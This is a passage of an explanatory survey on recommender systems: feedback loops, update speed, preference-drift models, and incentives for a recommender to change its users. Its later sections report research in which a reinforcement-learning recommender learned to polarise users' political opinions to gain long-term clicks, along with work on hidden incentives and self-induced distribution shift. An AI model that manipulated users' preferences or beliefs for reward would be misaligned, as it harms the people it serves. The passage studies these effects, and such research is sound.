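This is the rate to expect if everyone saw the video. However, the estimate is unstable. It would have been 15% if one more non-gardener had clicked by chance, and 10% if none had. Adomavicius and colleagues list this instability among the method's known problems. The method also depends on some exploration, because no weight can correct the estimate if the system never shows the video to non-gardeners.

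In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make users both better off and less alike. They advise operators to store details of the recommender in use alongside users' behaviour, because the weights can't be worked out later without those details. They also warn that testing new models on old logs favours models that resemble the old one, because the logs contain responses to what the old model tended to show.

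### From days to minutes

ByteDance's Monolith system, which sends updated parameters to the live model about every minute, is the classic example in favour of fast updating. To measure the benefit, Liu and colleagues replayed a week of ad clicks from a public dataset. They trained a model on the first five days, then fed it the other two in slices, updating the copy that made predictions at different intervals. They measured how often the model scored a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one, where guessing would give 50%.

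| Updates to the serving model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None after the fifth day | 79.4% |
| Every 5 hours | 79.66% |
| Every hour | 79.78% |
| Every 30 minutes | 79.80% |

Most of the gain comes from updating a few times a day, and going from hourly to half-hourly updates adds almost nothing. In a live test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models, continuous updating improved the same measure by much more, 14% to 18% on each of seven days. The live test is closer to real use, but Liu and colleagues do not say how often they updated the comparison model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires updating within minutes rather than hours.

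Every minute, Monolith updates only the lists of numbers that represent recently active users and items. It updates the neural network shared by all users once a day, when traffic is lowest. The fast updates therefore mainly change what it has learned about particular people and videos, and the model takes longer to learn general patterns of behaviour.

Newer models depend less on retraining to respond quickly to what users do. *X Ranking Summary*, a developer's reading of the code X released in January 2026, says that each time a user opens the For You feed, the system fetches about 128 of their latest engagements, including posts they scrolled past. The model uses this history as input, so an action from a minute ago can change the next feed before any retraining. Generative recommenders use histories in a similar way, predicting the next item in the sequence much as a language model predicts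 the next word.

Fast updates are most useful for new items and for interests that change quickly. Liu and colleagues justify minute-level updates on the grounds that a user's interest can move to another topic from one minute to the next. But an interest that brief may not justify hours of similar recommendations. *Twitter Thoughts For You* (2026), a long-time user's guide to X, quotes someone who saw one or two penguin posts in a calm feed, liked a penguin picture and found that 80% of the feed was instantly about penguins. That figure is one person's estimate, but such a sudden change suggests that the model was reacting to recent history without being retrained. An operator can dampen these swings by limiting the influence of any single action, but recommendations will then adapt more slowly to real changes in interest.

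Frequent updates can also make a model overreact to a burst of early activity. Suppose the first 200 people to see a new post are mostly fans of its author, and 30 of them like it. If the model does not allow for who they were, it will expect about 15% of strangers to like it too, when the true figure may be 3%. The estimate will fall once strangers ignore the post, but by then thousands may have seen it. Systems that update frequently also learn first from the reactions that arrive soonest. A like arrives within seconds, while a purchase may take days and regret may never be logged.

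Frequent updates also spread errors faster. If at 9 a.m. a faulty version of an app starts logging every autoplayed video as a like, and engineers notice at noon, a system that updates every minute will already have sent out 180 faulty updates, whereas one that trains overnight will have sent out none, and the engineers can delete the bad records before its next run.

Backups limit the damage to the model. Monolith saves a copy of its parameters once a day, and Liu and colleagues were surprised to find that this was enough. They calculated that if one of 1,000 machines fails every ten days, the system loses a day of feedback from 15,000 of its 15 million users, with hardly any loss of quality. Rolling back the entire model would lose a day of updates for every user. In the replay of ad clicks, a model up to two days old was only about 0.4 percentage points less accurate, though the live test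 suggests that the loss could be much larger. After a rollback, the log still contains what users did while the faulty model chose their feeds, and temporary boosts are hard to undo for the same reason.

### Which actions, whose and how far back

The operator first has to decide which actions count as signs of interest. Clicks are plentiful, but users click before they know what an item is like. Adomavicius and colleagues point out that users also buy before they know, which is why confirmed buyers leave so many one-star and two-star reviews. A shop that trains on ratings instead of purchases learns more about what people were glad to have bought, but from far fewer examples.

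In experiments that Adomavicius and colleagues describe, researchers artificially raised or lowered the predicted rating that people saw. After trying the item, people who had seen a raised prediction rated it higher, and people who had seen a lowered one rated it lower. The researchers call this "preference pollution". If the system predicts 4.5 stars for a film that a user would have given 3.5, and the prediction nudges her to 4, the system's error looks half as large as it is. The system then trains on her 4 as if the prediction hadn't influenced it.

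Operators can replace some click data with survey answers. They ask a small sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and add that prediction to the post's score. Operators can avoid biasing the answers by not showing users the predictions, but the surveys still cover only posts the system has shown and people willing to answer.

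Heavy users also influence the model more than light users do, because they generate more of the log. Suppose 10% of users view 400 items a day and the rest view 20. The heavy users then supply 69% of the training examples, and a model that minimises its average error will mostly fit them. The filters in ByteDance's Monolith system may add to the imbalance. They leave out users and items that appear only a handful of times, because the model cannot learn much about them and excluding them does not reduce accuracy. But that accuracy is averaged over all the examples, and the people affected contribute very few. Chaney and colleagues recommend checking how results differ across users instead of reporting only averages.

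A long engagement history captures lasting tastes but also retains outdated ones, while a short one reflects the user's current mood. Monolith deletes entries for users and items after a period of inactivity, which engineers can set separately for each type of data. X's limit of about 128 engagements applies regardless of how old they are. If posts scrolled past count towards it, someone who goes through 300 posts a day fills it in less than half a day, while an occasional visitor's history may go back weeks.

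### X restores a missing signal

In July 2026 X found that its recommender had been running without data on mutual follows, according to a statement by Nikita Bier, then its head of product, that Hutchinson quoted. Friends had therefore appeared less often in the replies to a user's posts, and the reply section felt like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". X responded with the boost for mutuals described earlier, which Bier called "a small tweak". He also expected it to help groups form around shared interests. His statement did not say how long the data had been missing.

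Reporters disagreed about what had changed. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, described a boost for a user's replies in friends' comment sections, while Hutchinson wrote about posts in the feed. The August code confirms at least Hutchinson's version.

A gap like this can reinforce itself. If the model ranks friends' posts too low, users see fewer of them and have fewer chances to reply. The next model then trains on a log in which friends seem to matter less than they do. Restoring the signal corrects the ranking at once, but the model has to train on new behaviour before its predictions catch up.

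The only effect X has reported is the fall in ragebait that Bier described in the post quoted by 404 Media. Some users have made rough counts of how much of their For You feed comes from accounts they follow. *Twitter Thoughts For You* reports that the roughly 300 accounts its author follows supplied 27% of his feed in April and 37% of the first 300 items after the July change. With 300 items, chance alone could move the share by about five percentage points either way, and X may have changed other things between the counts. In February the researcher Jonathan Stray counted 16% in his own feed, and two people who repeated his test got 5% and 11%. Twitter put the figure at around 50% in 2023.

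The change affected some feeds far more than others. One user reported that 90% of the feed now came from followed accounts and compared it to walking into a party full of acquaintances. Two others saw only mutuals. One of them, who follows more than 4,000 accounts, asked for a few popular posts from the rest of the site, and the other wanted more exploration again.

These reports come from people who noticed a difference and chose to post about it. The boost was site-wide, so outsiders had no unaffected group to compare these users with. X could have created a comparison group by keeping the old ranking for a random few per cent of users, but Bier doesn't mention one in his statements.

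## How repeated recommendations change what users want and post

A simulation that holds users' tastes fixed can show their choices converging, but it cannot show their preferences changing. To model that change, researchers need a rule for how a person's taste responds to each recommendation. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns three effects from psychology into such rules.

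### Three psychological effects as equations

In each equation, "taste" and "item" are lists of numbers like the embeddings described earlier, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the effect.

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In 1968 someone attended a course at Oregon State University inside a black bag, and the other students were hostile at first but later became friendly. The equation is

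change in taste = γ × (item − taste)

Each recommendation moves a user's taste a fixed fraction of the way towards the item, whether or not the user liked it. The experiments that most resemble a feed come from advertising. In one, people saw pictures of made-up products in different proportions. Each additional viewing raised their rating of those proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

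Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat what brings a reward and avoid what brings a punishment. Curmei and colleagues treat an item as a reward if it is better than the user has come to expect:

change in taste = γ × |surprise| × (±item − taste)

The surprise is the gap between the user's rating of this item and an average of her earlier ratings, in which recent ones count most. A pleasant surprise moves taste towards the item (the plus sign), and an unpleasant one moves it towards the item's opposite (the minus sign). An item that is exactly as good as expected changes nothing. (The printed formula for the surprise has the opposite sign, which contradicts the paper's own explanation and is presumably a slip.)

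When the researchers simulated this rule with a recommender that always picks the top-scoring item, the simulated users went through cycles. Their liking for one kind of item grew until their expectations caught up. Then a small disappointment started a decline into complete boredom, and eventually something else caught their interest. They found no such cycles in the psychology research they reviewed, which may mean the equation is wrong.

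Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of happiness to return to its usual level after a change. Here taste drifts back to a fixed baseline, whatever the feed shows:

change in taste = γ × (baseline − taste)

The experiments behind this equation support it rather loosely. Listeners rated a song 15 points lower out of 100 after a minute than after ten seconds, and students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points in three days. These results show that enjoyment of a particular thing fades, but not that a taste acquired over months will return to where it began, which is what the equation assumes. Curmei and colleagues did not fit any of the three equations to data from a real recommender.

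### A worked example

Mere exposure and hedonic adaptation together make a small model that anyone can solve by hand. Let *x* be how provocative a user likes political videos to be, and *x₀* her taste when she joins the app. The feed always shows her videos slightly more provocative than she currently prefers, at *x* + *b*. The operator's constant tilt, *b*, might result from a high weight on replies. Each video moves her taste towards it by *a·b*, and her original taste pulls her back by *r·(x₀ − x)*:

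new x = x + a·b + r·(x₀ − x)

At first nothing pulls her back, because she is still at *x₀*. The pull grows as she moves away, and her taste stops moving when the two forces are equal:

a·b = r·(x − x₀), so the lasting shift is x − x₀ = a·b / r

With *a* = 0.02, *b* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.01, the lasting shift is 0.002 / 0.01 = 0.2. She ends up twice as far from her original taste as any single video was from her taste at the time. The shift after *t* steps is

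(a·b / r) × (1 − (1 − r)ᵗ)

which after 100 steps gives 0.2 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 0.13. With *r* = 0 nothing ever pulls her back, and the drift of 0.002 per step never stops.

| Shift after | r = 0.01 | r = 0.001 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 100 steps | 0.127 | 0.190 | 0.200 |
| 200 steps | 0.173 | 0.363 | 0.400 |
| In the end | 0.2 | 2.0 | no limit |

After ten steps the three users are almost indistinguishable, although one of them will eventually move ten times as far as another. A short experiment can therefore measure *a·b* fairly well but reveal almost nothing about the lasting shift, which depends on *r*. Recovery also depends on *r*. If the operator removes the tilt, half of the shift disappears within 69 steps at *r* = 0.01 and within 693 steps at *r* = 0.001, but at *r* = 0 the shift is permanent. The length of a step is not specified in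 the model. A heavy user gets through 100 steps in a day if each step is one video, but takes more than three months if each step is a day's viewing.

The result depends heavily on the feed following the user. If the operator trains the model only once, the videos stay at *x₀* + *b* while her taste moves. Her taste then shifts by *a·b* / (*a* + *r*), which in this example is about 0.067, a third of the lasting shift that the same tilt produces under continuous training. Even with *r* = 0, the shift stops at 0.1, because her taste then matches the videos.

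Users' tastes can keep drifting without limit only if there is also an endless supply of more provocative videos. Curmei and colleagues proved that with a fixed set of items, no sequence of recommendations can make tastes drift without limit under any mix of the three effects they model. But the catalogue can expand to include more provocative videos if creators notice what the feed promotes.

The model assumes that the user watches what the feed shows her and that this always moves her closer to what she watches. It therefore leaves out people who find the videos obnoxious and close the app. It also assumes that nothing except the feed influences her and that her baseline, *x₀*, never changes. The fixed baseline is probably the least realistic assumption over several years. If *x₀* slowly followed *x*, the pull back towards it would weaken and she could drift much further.

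### When tastes run away and when they settle

Published models of how recommendations change users' preferences make different assumptions and reach different conclusions. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied what happens to a user's interest in an item or category that a feed keeps showing indefinitely. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), most of them at Facebook, added a recommender that learns from the user's responses in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) assumed that users' tastes move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, by Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), is about AI models that generate images or text and train on the outputs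 users pick, while users' preferences adapt to what the models produce.

| Model | Taste goes to an extreme if... | Taste settles if... |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | nothing pulls it back (r = 0) | something does (r > 0) |
| Jiang and colleagues | interest in an item feeds on itself | interest has a stable balance point, or the feed stops showing the item |
| Kalimeris and colleagues | the user has any preference at all | the user is exactly indifferent to everything |
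| Dean and Morgenstern | the feed keeps showing the same item | the feed mixes items whose pulls balance |
| Wei and colleagues | the model trains only on outputs users picked | each round includes enough outside data |

The simplest version of the model by Jiang and colleagues has the form

new interest = (1 + k) × interest + c

The worked example is the case *k* = −*r*. Interest settles whenever *k* lies between −2 and 0. If *k* is positive, the distance from the balance point grows by the same percentage at every step, so at *k* = 0.01 it doubles about every 70 steps. Steady drift occurs only at exactly *k* = 0. The researchers are right to call that exact value improbable, but the table above shows that a very weak pull looks much like steady drift for a long time.

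In one set of simulations, clicking on an item raised the user's interest in it and not clicking lowered it, and the user was more likely to click on items that interested her more. Interest above the midpoint therefore tended to rise further. The user saw five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Every recommender pushed her interests towards extremes, including one that picked items at random, which was by far the slowest. A recommender that knew her interests perfectly was faster than those that had to learn them by exploring.

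Exploring with a little random noise made the perfect recommender push interests to extremes faster, because it uncovered items whose appeal grew more quickly than that of the current favourites. Only larger amounts slowed the process. Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous exploration and a steadily growing pool of items, so that the feed never has to repeat any item indefinitely. A short-video app constantly gets new videos but gains new categories much more slowly, and a user can become obsessed with a category without seeing the same video twice.

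Kalimeris and colleagues assume that if the system predicts a user will like an item, her true chance of liking it is a bit higher than predicted, and if it predicts she will dislike the item, her true chance is a bit lower. For example, if the system predicts a 62% chance that she will like a certain kind of video, her true chance is 79% with the sensitivity used in most of their simulations. Once the system has corrected its prediction to 79%, her true chance is 85%, and the next two corrections bring it to 86% and 87%. The researchers proved that preferences become stronger at every step, but in this example most of the change happens in the first two corrections, and later changes are small.

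Curmei and colleagues object to both models. They consider the unlimited interest in one kind of content that Jiang and colleagues predict implausible. In the Facebook model, the system's estimate directly affects the user's true taste, and they object that this may get the causes wrong. The second objection seems to merit more weight because it concerns the assumption that produces the result. A user responds to videos and has no access to the system's estimate, so the model would need an explanation for why her taste stays ahead of it.

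The Facebook paper also reports a field test. The researchers looked for users whose recommendations over a week had included, on average, more than 25% videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. They multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the first group saw fewer and fewer of these videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions with all content rose by up to 2%.

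The test shows that these users' feeds had become narrower than suited them, but not that their tastes had changed. The researchers measured only what people saw and how much they interacted, and the model may have given too much weight to a few curious clicks. If anything, the result fits the theory of amplification poorly, because users whose appetite for such videos had grown with every recommendation should have interacted less when most of the videos disappeared.

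Dean and Morgenstern's model has no such runaway growth, because it represents a taste as a direction without a strength. A user's affinity for an item runs from −1 (the opposite of her taste) to 1 (a perfect match). Each time she sees the item, her taste turns towards it in proportion to how much she likes it, or away from it if she dislikes it. If she starts with an affinity of 0.2 and the step size is 0.1, her affinity is 0.81 after 20 showings of the same item and above 0.99 after 50. If she starts at −0.2 instead, her affinity falls towards −1 at the same rate.

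In this model, a recommender can therefore get high ratings with any item the user mildly likes, if it repeats the item often enough. This repetition also makes users' tastes less varied, an effect Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. If the feed keeps showing each user the nearest item in the catalogue, a thousand people with slightly different tastes around the same item all end up with the same taste. Whether a recommender gains from changing tastes in practice depends on what its operator trains it to do.

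The proposed remedy for recommendations that shift a user's taste is to show a random mix. For example, a user might like films halfway between comedy and drama, on a service that has only mostly comic films and mostly dramatic ones. A feed that always shows her the comic ones turns her into a comedy fan, while one that picks between the two kinds with equal odds keeps her near the middle. Her taste will settle there only if she becomes less impressionable over time; otherwise each film will keep shifting it. The operator also needs to know her original taste, but has to infer it from her reactions to films that are already changing it.

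The mix has to suit the user, because random content alone does much less. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example in which opinions run from 0 to 1 and the feed always shows users content from the end of the scale nearer their own opinion. Everyone who starts above 0.5 drifts to 1, and those who start below it drift to 0. If a fifth of the recommendations are random instead, the average item for the first group is at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Someone who started at 0.6 now hovers around 0.9, which is less extreme than 1 but still far from 0.6.

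Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator for 20 rounds on pictures that simulated users had picked from its output. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%, and when they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate. But when 90% of the training data in each round came from a balanced set of real photographs, all ten kinds of picture stayed close to their original shares, whichever kind the users preferred at first.

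Changing preferences contributed little to this collapse. The simulated users moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, and they had a strong favourite from the beginning. The collapse still occurred when the researchers varied that rate. Most of it came from training on the model's own selected output, much like the convergence in simulations of recommenders whose users have fixed tastes. For users as choosy as those in the experiment, the proof guarantees a single stable outcome only if the pictures they pick make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. The researchers describe this limit as conservative, and a share of 10% was stable in the experiment. For a feed, the nearest equivalent of the real photographs would be responses to items the recommender did not choose.

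### Twenty years of Amazon book ratings

Whether users' tastes drift without limit in these models depends mostly on whether the designers included something to counteract the drift, so settling the question requires data. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, used about 51 million book ratings from some 15 million Amazon customers between 1998 and 2018 to investigate whether Amazon's recommender had made it harder for people to change their preferences.

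Rystrøm's measure, Barrier-to-Exit, comes from Rakova and Chowdhury's *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019). It is meant to capture how much effort a user must make before a system recognises that her preferences have changed. For a reader who used to love thrillers, Rystrøm added up her ratings in each period, weighting each book by how closely it was related to thrillers. Her normal range was her recent average plus or minus two standard deviations. If her score went above that range and later fell below it, he counted this as a change of preference. The barrier is the sum of her scores in between, so it is high if she kept rating thrillers for a long time before the drop.

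Only 50,626 users had enough ratings and a clear enough change to qualify. Among them, the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over 20 years, after Rystrøm adjusted for how many books each person had rated. The statistical evidence for the trend is very strong, but its meaning is much less clear.

The sample consists of unusually active reviewers whose preferences did change. It excludes anyone the recommender had permanently locked into thrillers, because she would never drop below her normal range. It also excludes anyone who switched from one rating to the next, because the measure needs ratings in between. Changes in who gets counted could produce a trend even if no individual found it harder to change.

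Ratings are also a poor substitute for browsing and buying, which are probably most of what Amazon's recommender learns from. The selected users had rated 43 books on average, and the few observations from the early years strongly influence the trend. The most serious problem is the lack of a comparison group. Amazon's catalogue, its customers and their reviewing habits all changed between 1998 and 2018, and any of these changes could have raised the barrier; Rystrøm says that he did not find a "smoking gun".

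In a study of the film site MovieLens, the variety of films that users came across shrank slightly over time, but it shrank less for people who followed the site's recommendations than for those who did not. Some narrowing apparently happens without recommendations, so they may not be the cause whenever it occurs.

### What feedback teaches people to post

Users of social networks also write the posts that other users see, and operant conditioning fits this behaviour more naturally. Posting is an action, likes and shares are the reward, and the posts and reactions are both publicly recorded.

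In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users and found that people whose outraged tweets received more likes and shares were more likely to express outrage later. A news event that angers everyone could raise both outrage and likes, so the researchers also ran two experiments, with 240 participants in total, which supported the same conclusion. Users also adapted to the people around them. Feedback made less difference in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, presumably because people there did not need likes to learn what was normal.

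The operator strongly influences this feedback because it decides how many people see each post. Suppose an author writes a calm post and an angry one about the same news. The feed shows the calm post to 200 people, and 5% of them like it. Its model predicts that the angry post will draw replies, so the feed shows that post to 600 people, and 4% of them like it. Readers slightly preferred the calm post, but it got 10 likes and the angry one got 24. An author who goes by the number of likes will learn what the feed promotes but mistake it for what readers want. European political parties described much the same experience after Facebook changed its feed ranking in 2018.

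*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary published in November in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* (Clementson 2026), argues that researchers keep asking whether ranked feeds change readers' beliefs and overlook the effect on the people who post. Clementson argues that ranking rewards some messages, people learn what spreads when they post, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. In his newsletter *Never Met a Science*, Kevin Munger goes further and calls the audience's feedback on producers "by far the largest effect" of social media. His opinion is hard to test because that requires comparing the posts people write under one ranking with those they would have written under another.

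The supply of posts can also change because some authors give up, even if no one learns anything. De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate this with readers on an imaginary platform, where 1,000 users form two groups of almost equal size. At each step, the platform finds something to recommend to 50% of one group and 40% of the other. Users who get no recommendation leave, and the newcomers who replace them tend to resemble the users who remain. The second group eventually shrinks to a small minority, although no one's preferences have changed. Something similar could happen to authors if those whose calm posts reach nobody stop posting. The logged posts would then be angrier overall, even if every remaining author wrote exactly as before.

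The effects of ranking on what people post are hard to detect in the usual experiment, where researchers change the feeds of some randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest. Both groups read posts by the same authors, who write for an audience that mostly still has the old ranking. If ranking has made everyone's posts angrier, both groups see angrier posts, and the comparison doesn't reveal the change. Switching to a chronological feed doesn't remove the effect either, because the authors users follow still write for the algorithmic feed.

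## When a recommender gains by changing its users

A recommender trained to get the next click is scored only on that click. If its operator instead trains it to maximise engagement over several months, its score also depends on the user's future tastes, which its recommendations can change.

Suppose a feed shows a user 100 items a month, either news reports or partisan commentary. She currently clicks on 30% of the news and 20% of the commentary. A month of commentary would raise her click rate on it to 50%, while a month of news would change neither rate.

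| Feed in both months | Clicks in month 1 | Clicks in month 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Commentary | 20 | 50 | 70 |

A recommender trained for the next click shows the user news in both months, because news gets 30 clicks and commentary gets 20. One trained for total clicks over the two months shows her commentary, which gets 10 fewer clicks than news would in the first month but 20 more in the second. The gain comes entirely from changing her taste, since she liked news better at the start.

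Researchers say that the second recommender has an incentive to change her, meaning only that changing her would raise the score. Nobody has to plan this, because training reinforces whatever recommendations tend to come before high totals.

The arithmetic also doesn't show whether the change is bad for her. It would be the same if the commentary were classical music, and she might be grateful for that change.

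### The planning horizon

How far ahead the training counts engagement is called the planning horizon, and the operator chooses it. The usual setting is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

total = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

In the example, commentary beats news if 20 + 50γ > 30 + 30γ, which means γ above 0.5.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why a longer horizon tends to strengthen the incentive to change users. If a change takes ten steps, training can reward it only by counting at least ten steps, and it takes time for later gains to make up for early losses. For a simple case with one possible, irreversible change, the paper proves that changing the user is the best strategy over a long enough horizon if the system can get more reward per step from the changed user than it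 ever could from the original one.

A short horizon causes a different problem. Suppose the feed could also show clickbait, which gets 35 clicks in the first month but only 10 in the second, because by then the user has learned that the headlines disappoint. If the feed must show only one kind of content, clickbait scores highest when γ is below 0.25, news when it is between 0.25 and 0.5, and commentary when it is above 0.5. A real operator doesn't know these thresholds, which differ between users. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

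### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested whether a standard reinforcement learning algorithm would learn by itself to manipulate users' opinions as part of a strategy to maximise long-term engagement. They call this user tampering. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of actions.

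Under their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. A recommender that changes tastes only as a side effect doesn't meet this definition.

In their simulation, each user received 30 political posts, and for each one the recommender chose a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers assumed that posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance. They based this assumption loosely on studies of polarisation on social media.

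Showing this user only left-wing posts would bring 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks if nothing changed. If eight right-wing posts pushed her to the limit, the total would be 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks.

The trained recommender learned a strategy of this kind. It tested left-wing users with centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the posts. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it went back to left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user, whom it could not usefully polarise, got recommendations that matched that user's original tastes. The recommender also used the strategy on users it had not been trained on.

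However, tampering earned little more reward than a crude alternative that picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck to the most successful one. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the algorithm kept settling on the manipulative strategy even though a safer one did nearly as well. The result could also be reassuring, since an operator could give up the manipulative strategy and lose little reward. About a third of the alternative's random posts came from the opposing side, so it also polarised users somewhat, which makes the comparison a little less clear.

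### How selecting among models can reveal an incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that training a recommender only for the next click can fail to stop it from changing its users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. For a recommender, this can be a change in who uses the service or in what those users want. A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can score higher by improving its predictions or by ending up with more predictable users.

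The researchers call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learning algorithm behaves as if it did not. To test for this, they built a simple game in which a learner either cooperates or defects each round. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the learners on the current round's reward alone, so they should defect, and with ordinary training they almost always did.

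Then the researchers added an outer loop, a second process that selects among learners. It ran many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth, slightly varying the copies' training settings. Many learners then cooperated, especially in large populations. A learner that happens to cooperate frequently is still benefiting from its earlier rounds when the outer loop compares scores, so it scores higher than a habitual defector and gets copied. This selection outweighs the effect of the learner's own training, which favours defecting.

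Selection was not always necessary. Q-learning, a common algorithm, kept cooperating in 80% to 90% of rounds in three out of five runs without any outer loop, although its discount factor was zero. It tended to repeat its actions, so most of its cooperative rounds followed other cooperative rounds, and cooperating seemed to bring an immediate reward.

The researchers next simulated a news recommender. At each step, a user arrived, a small neural network chose the top article, and the user clicked on something. Seeing an article on a topic always increased interest in that topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Users' tastes and the audience were therefore bound to shift, and the experiment tested whether an outer loop would make them shift more.

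With an outer loop that selected among 20 competing models for accuracy, predictions improved faster, the audience changed faster, and users' interests moved further from where they began. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Better models could account for some of these effects, so the experiment also compared models of equal accuracy. The outer loop led to larger shifts above 60% accuracy and smaller ones at low accuracy. Apparently only fairly good models could benefit from the incentive.

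The proposed remedy was to keep moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefits the next one. This worked well in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

### What companies train for

The main objection to this argument is that few operators seem to train recommenders over long horizons. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) write that companies typically optimise for immediate signals such as clicks. They add that even some well-known reinforcement-learning systems learn to match an existing ranking model instead of maximising long-term reward.

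YouTube is the best-known exception. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports live experiments there with a recommender trained by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), from Google, describes another, also tested live on YouTube, that estimated the long-term value of whole sets of recommendations.

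A practical obstacle is that operators mostly have to train on logs from an older system. Weighting can correct a skewed log, as described earlier. In a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), weighting let the new system find the best of ten items, which the old system had rarely shown.

Over a long series of recommendations, the correction becomes unstable. For each recommendation, it multiplies by the ratio of the new system's probability of making that recommendation to the old system's. If the new system is twice as likely to make each of ten recommendations, the series gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Developers therefore drop most of the ratios, which makes training steadier but less accurate about long-run effects. Matveev and colleagues kept several ratios where earlier work had kept one. Their system considers only a single music session and uses a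 discount factor of 0.9, so a like twenty tracks later counts about an eighth as much as a like now. They evaluated the system on recorded data without live users.

Most recent industrial work uses substitutes for long-term reward. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that Pinterest, an image-sharing site, does not train directly on return visits because they are rare, arrive late and are hard to trace to any one recommendation. The team therefore looked for behaviour that came before a lasting increase in use among people who had used the site on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them showed such an increase. Saving images and following long chains of related images predicted it, while shallow browsing predicted the opposite once the team allowed for how much people had seen.

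Pinterest's ranking model now also credits a recommendation with saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, with less credit the later they come. In live tests of three to four weeks, sessions with a meaningful action rose by up to 0.36%, and weekly users by about 0.1%.

Other companies report similar methods:

- Netflix gives more weight in training to engagement that separate models associate with long-term satisfaction, according to *GenRec* (2026).
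- The Chinese video app Kuaishou measured a new way of choosing between lists of videos by time spent and by a seven-day retention measure, which rose 0.351% and 0.048% in a week-long test described in *SWIM* (2026).
- For its search results, Kuaishou built a simulator that predicts whether users will return the next day, as *SaFRO* (2026) reports.
- In an earlier Pinterest test with about 12 million users in each group, ranking for return visits raised clicks on previously saved images by 0.95% to 1.42% over two months (*Save, Revisit, Retain*, 2025).

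These substitutes shorten the horizon, which should weaken the incentive to change users but doesn't remove it. A model that learns which images lead to more saves later in the session cannot distinguish an image that matched an existing interest from one that created a new interest.

Operators also run outer loops. Pinterest's team sets the score weights outside the ranking model, aiming to improve retention without hurting immediate engagement, then judges the result in live tests lasting weeks. The selection therefore covers a longer period than the model's own training, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Pinterest's selection is probably much weaker, because it adjusts a few weights, whereas the outer loop in those experiments copied entire models every few steps.

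In one case, Pinterest deliberately rewards new interests. When a user engages with an image unlike anything in her history, Pinterest doubles that image's weight in training, because the team believes that people stay if they find new uses for the site. The share of weekly users with two or more such uses rose by 0.18%. Many users would presumably welcome this.

There is very little evidence that a deployed recommender has learned to shift preferences for later gain. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. The company tests above do not settle the question, because time spent and return visits would rise whether a model served people's tastes better or changed them. The field experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closer, since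 its recommender adapted to behaviour that a temporary campaign had produced. But the operator started that change, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the recommender gave up early engagement to gain more later.

### Predicting the shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose that operators estimate a recommender's effect on users' preferences before they release it. Their method trains a neural network on logs of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose. The network learns to estimate each user's current preferences so that a fixed rule for how people choose, applied to those estimates, reproduces the logged choices.

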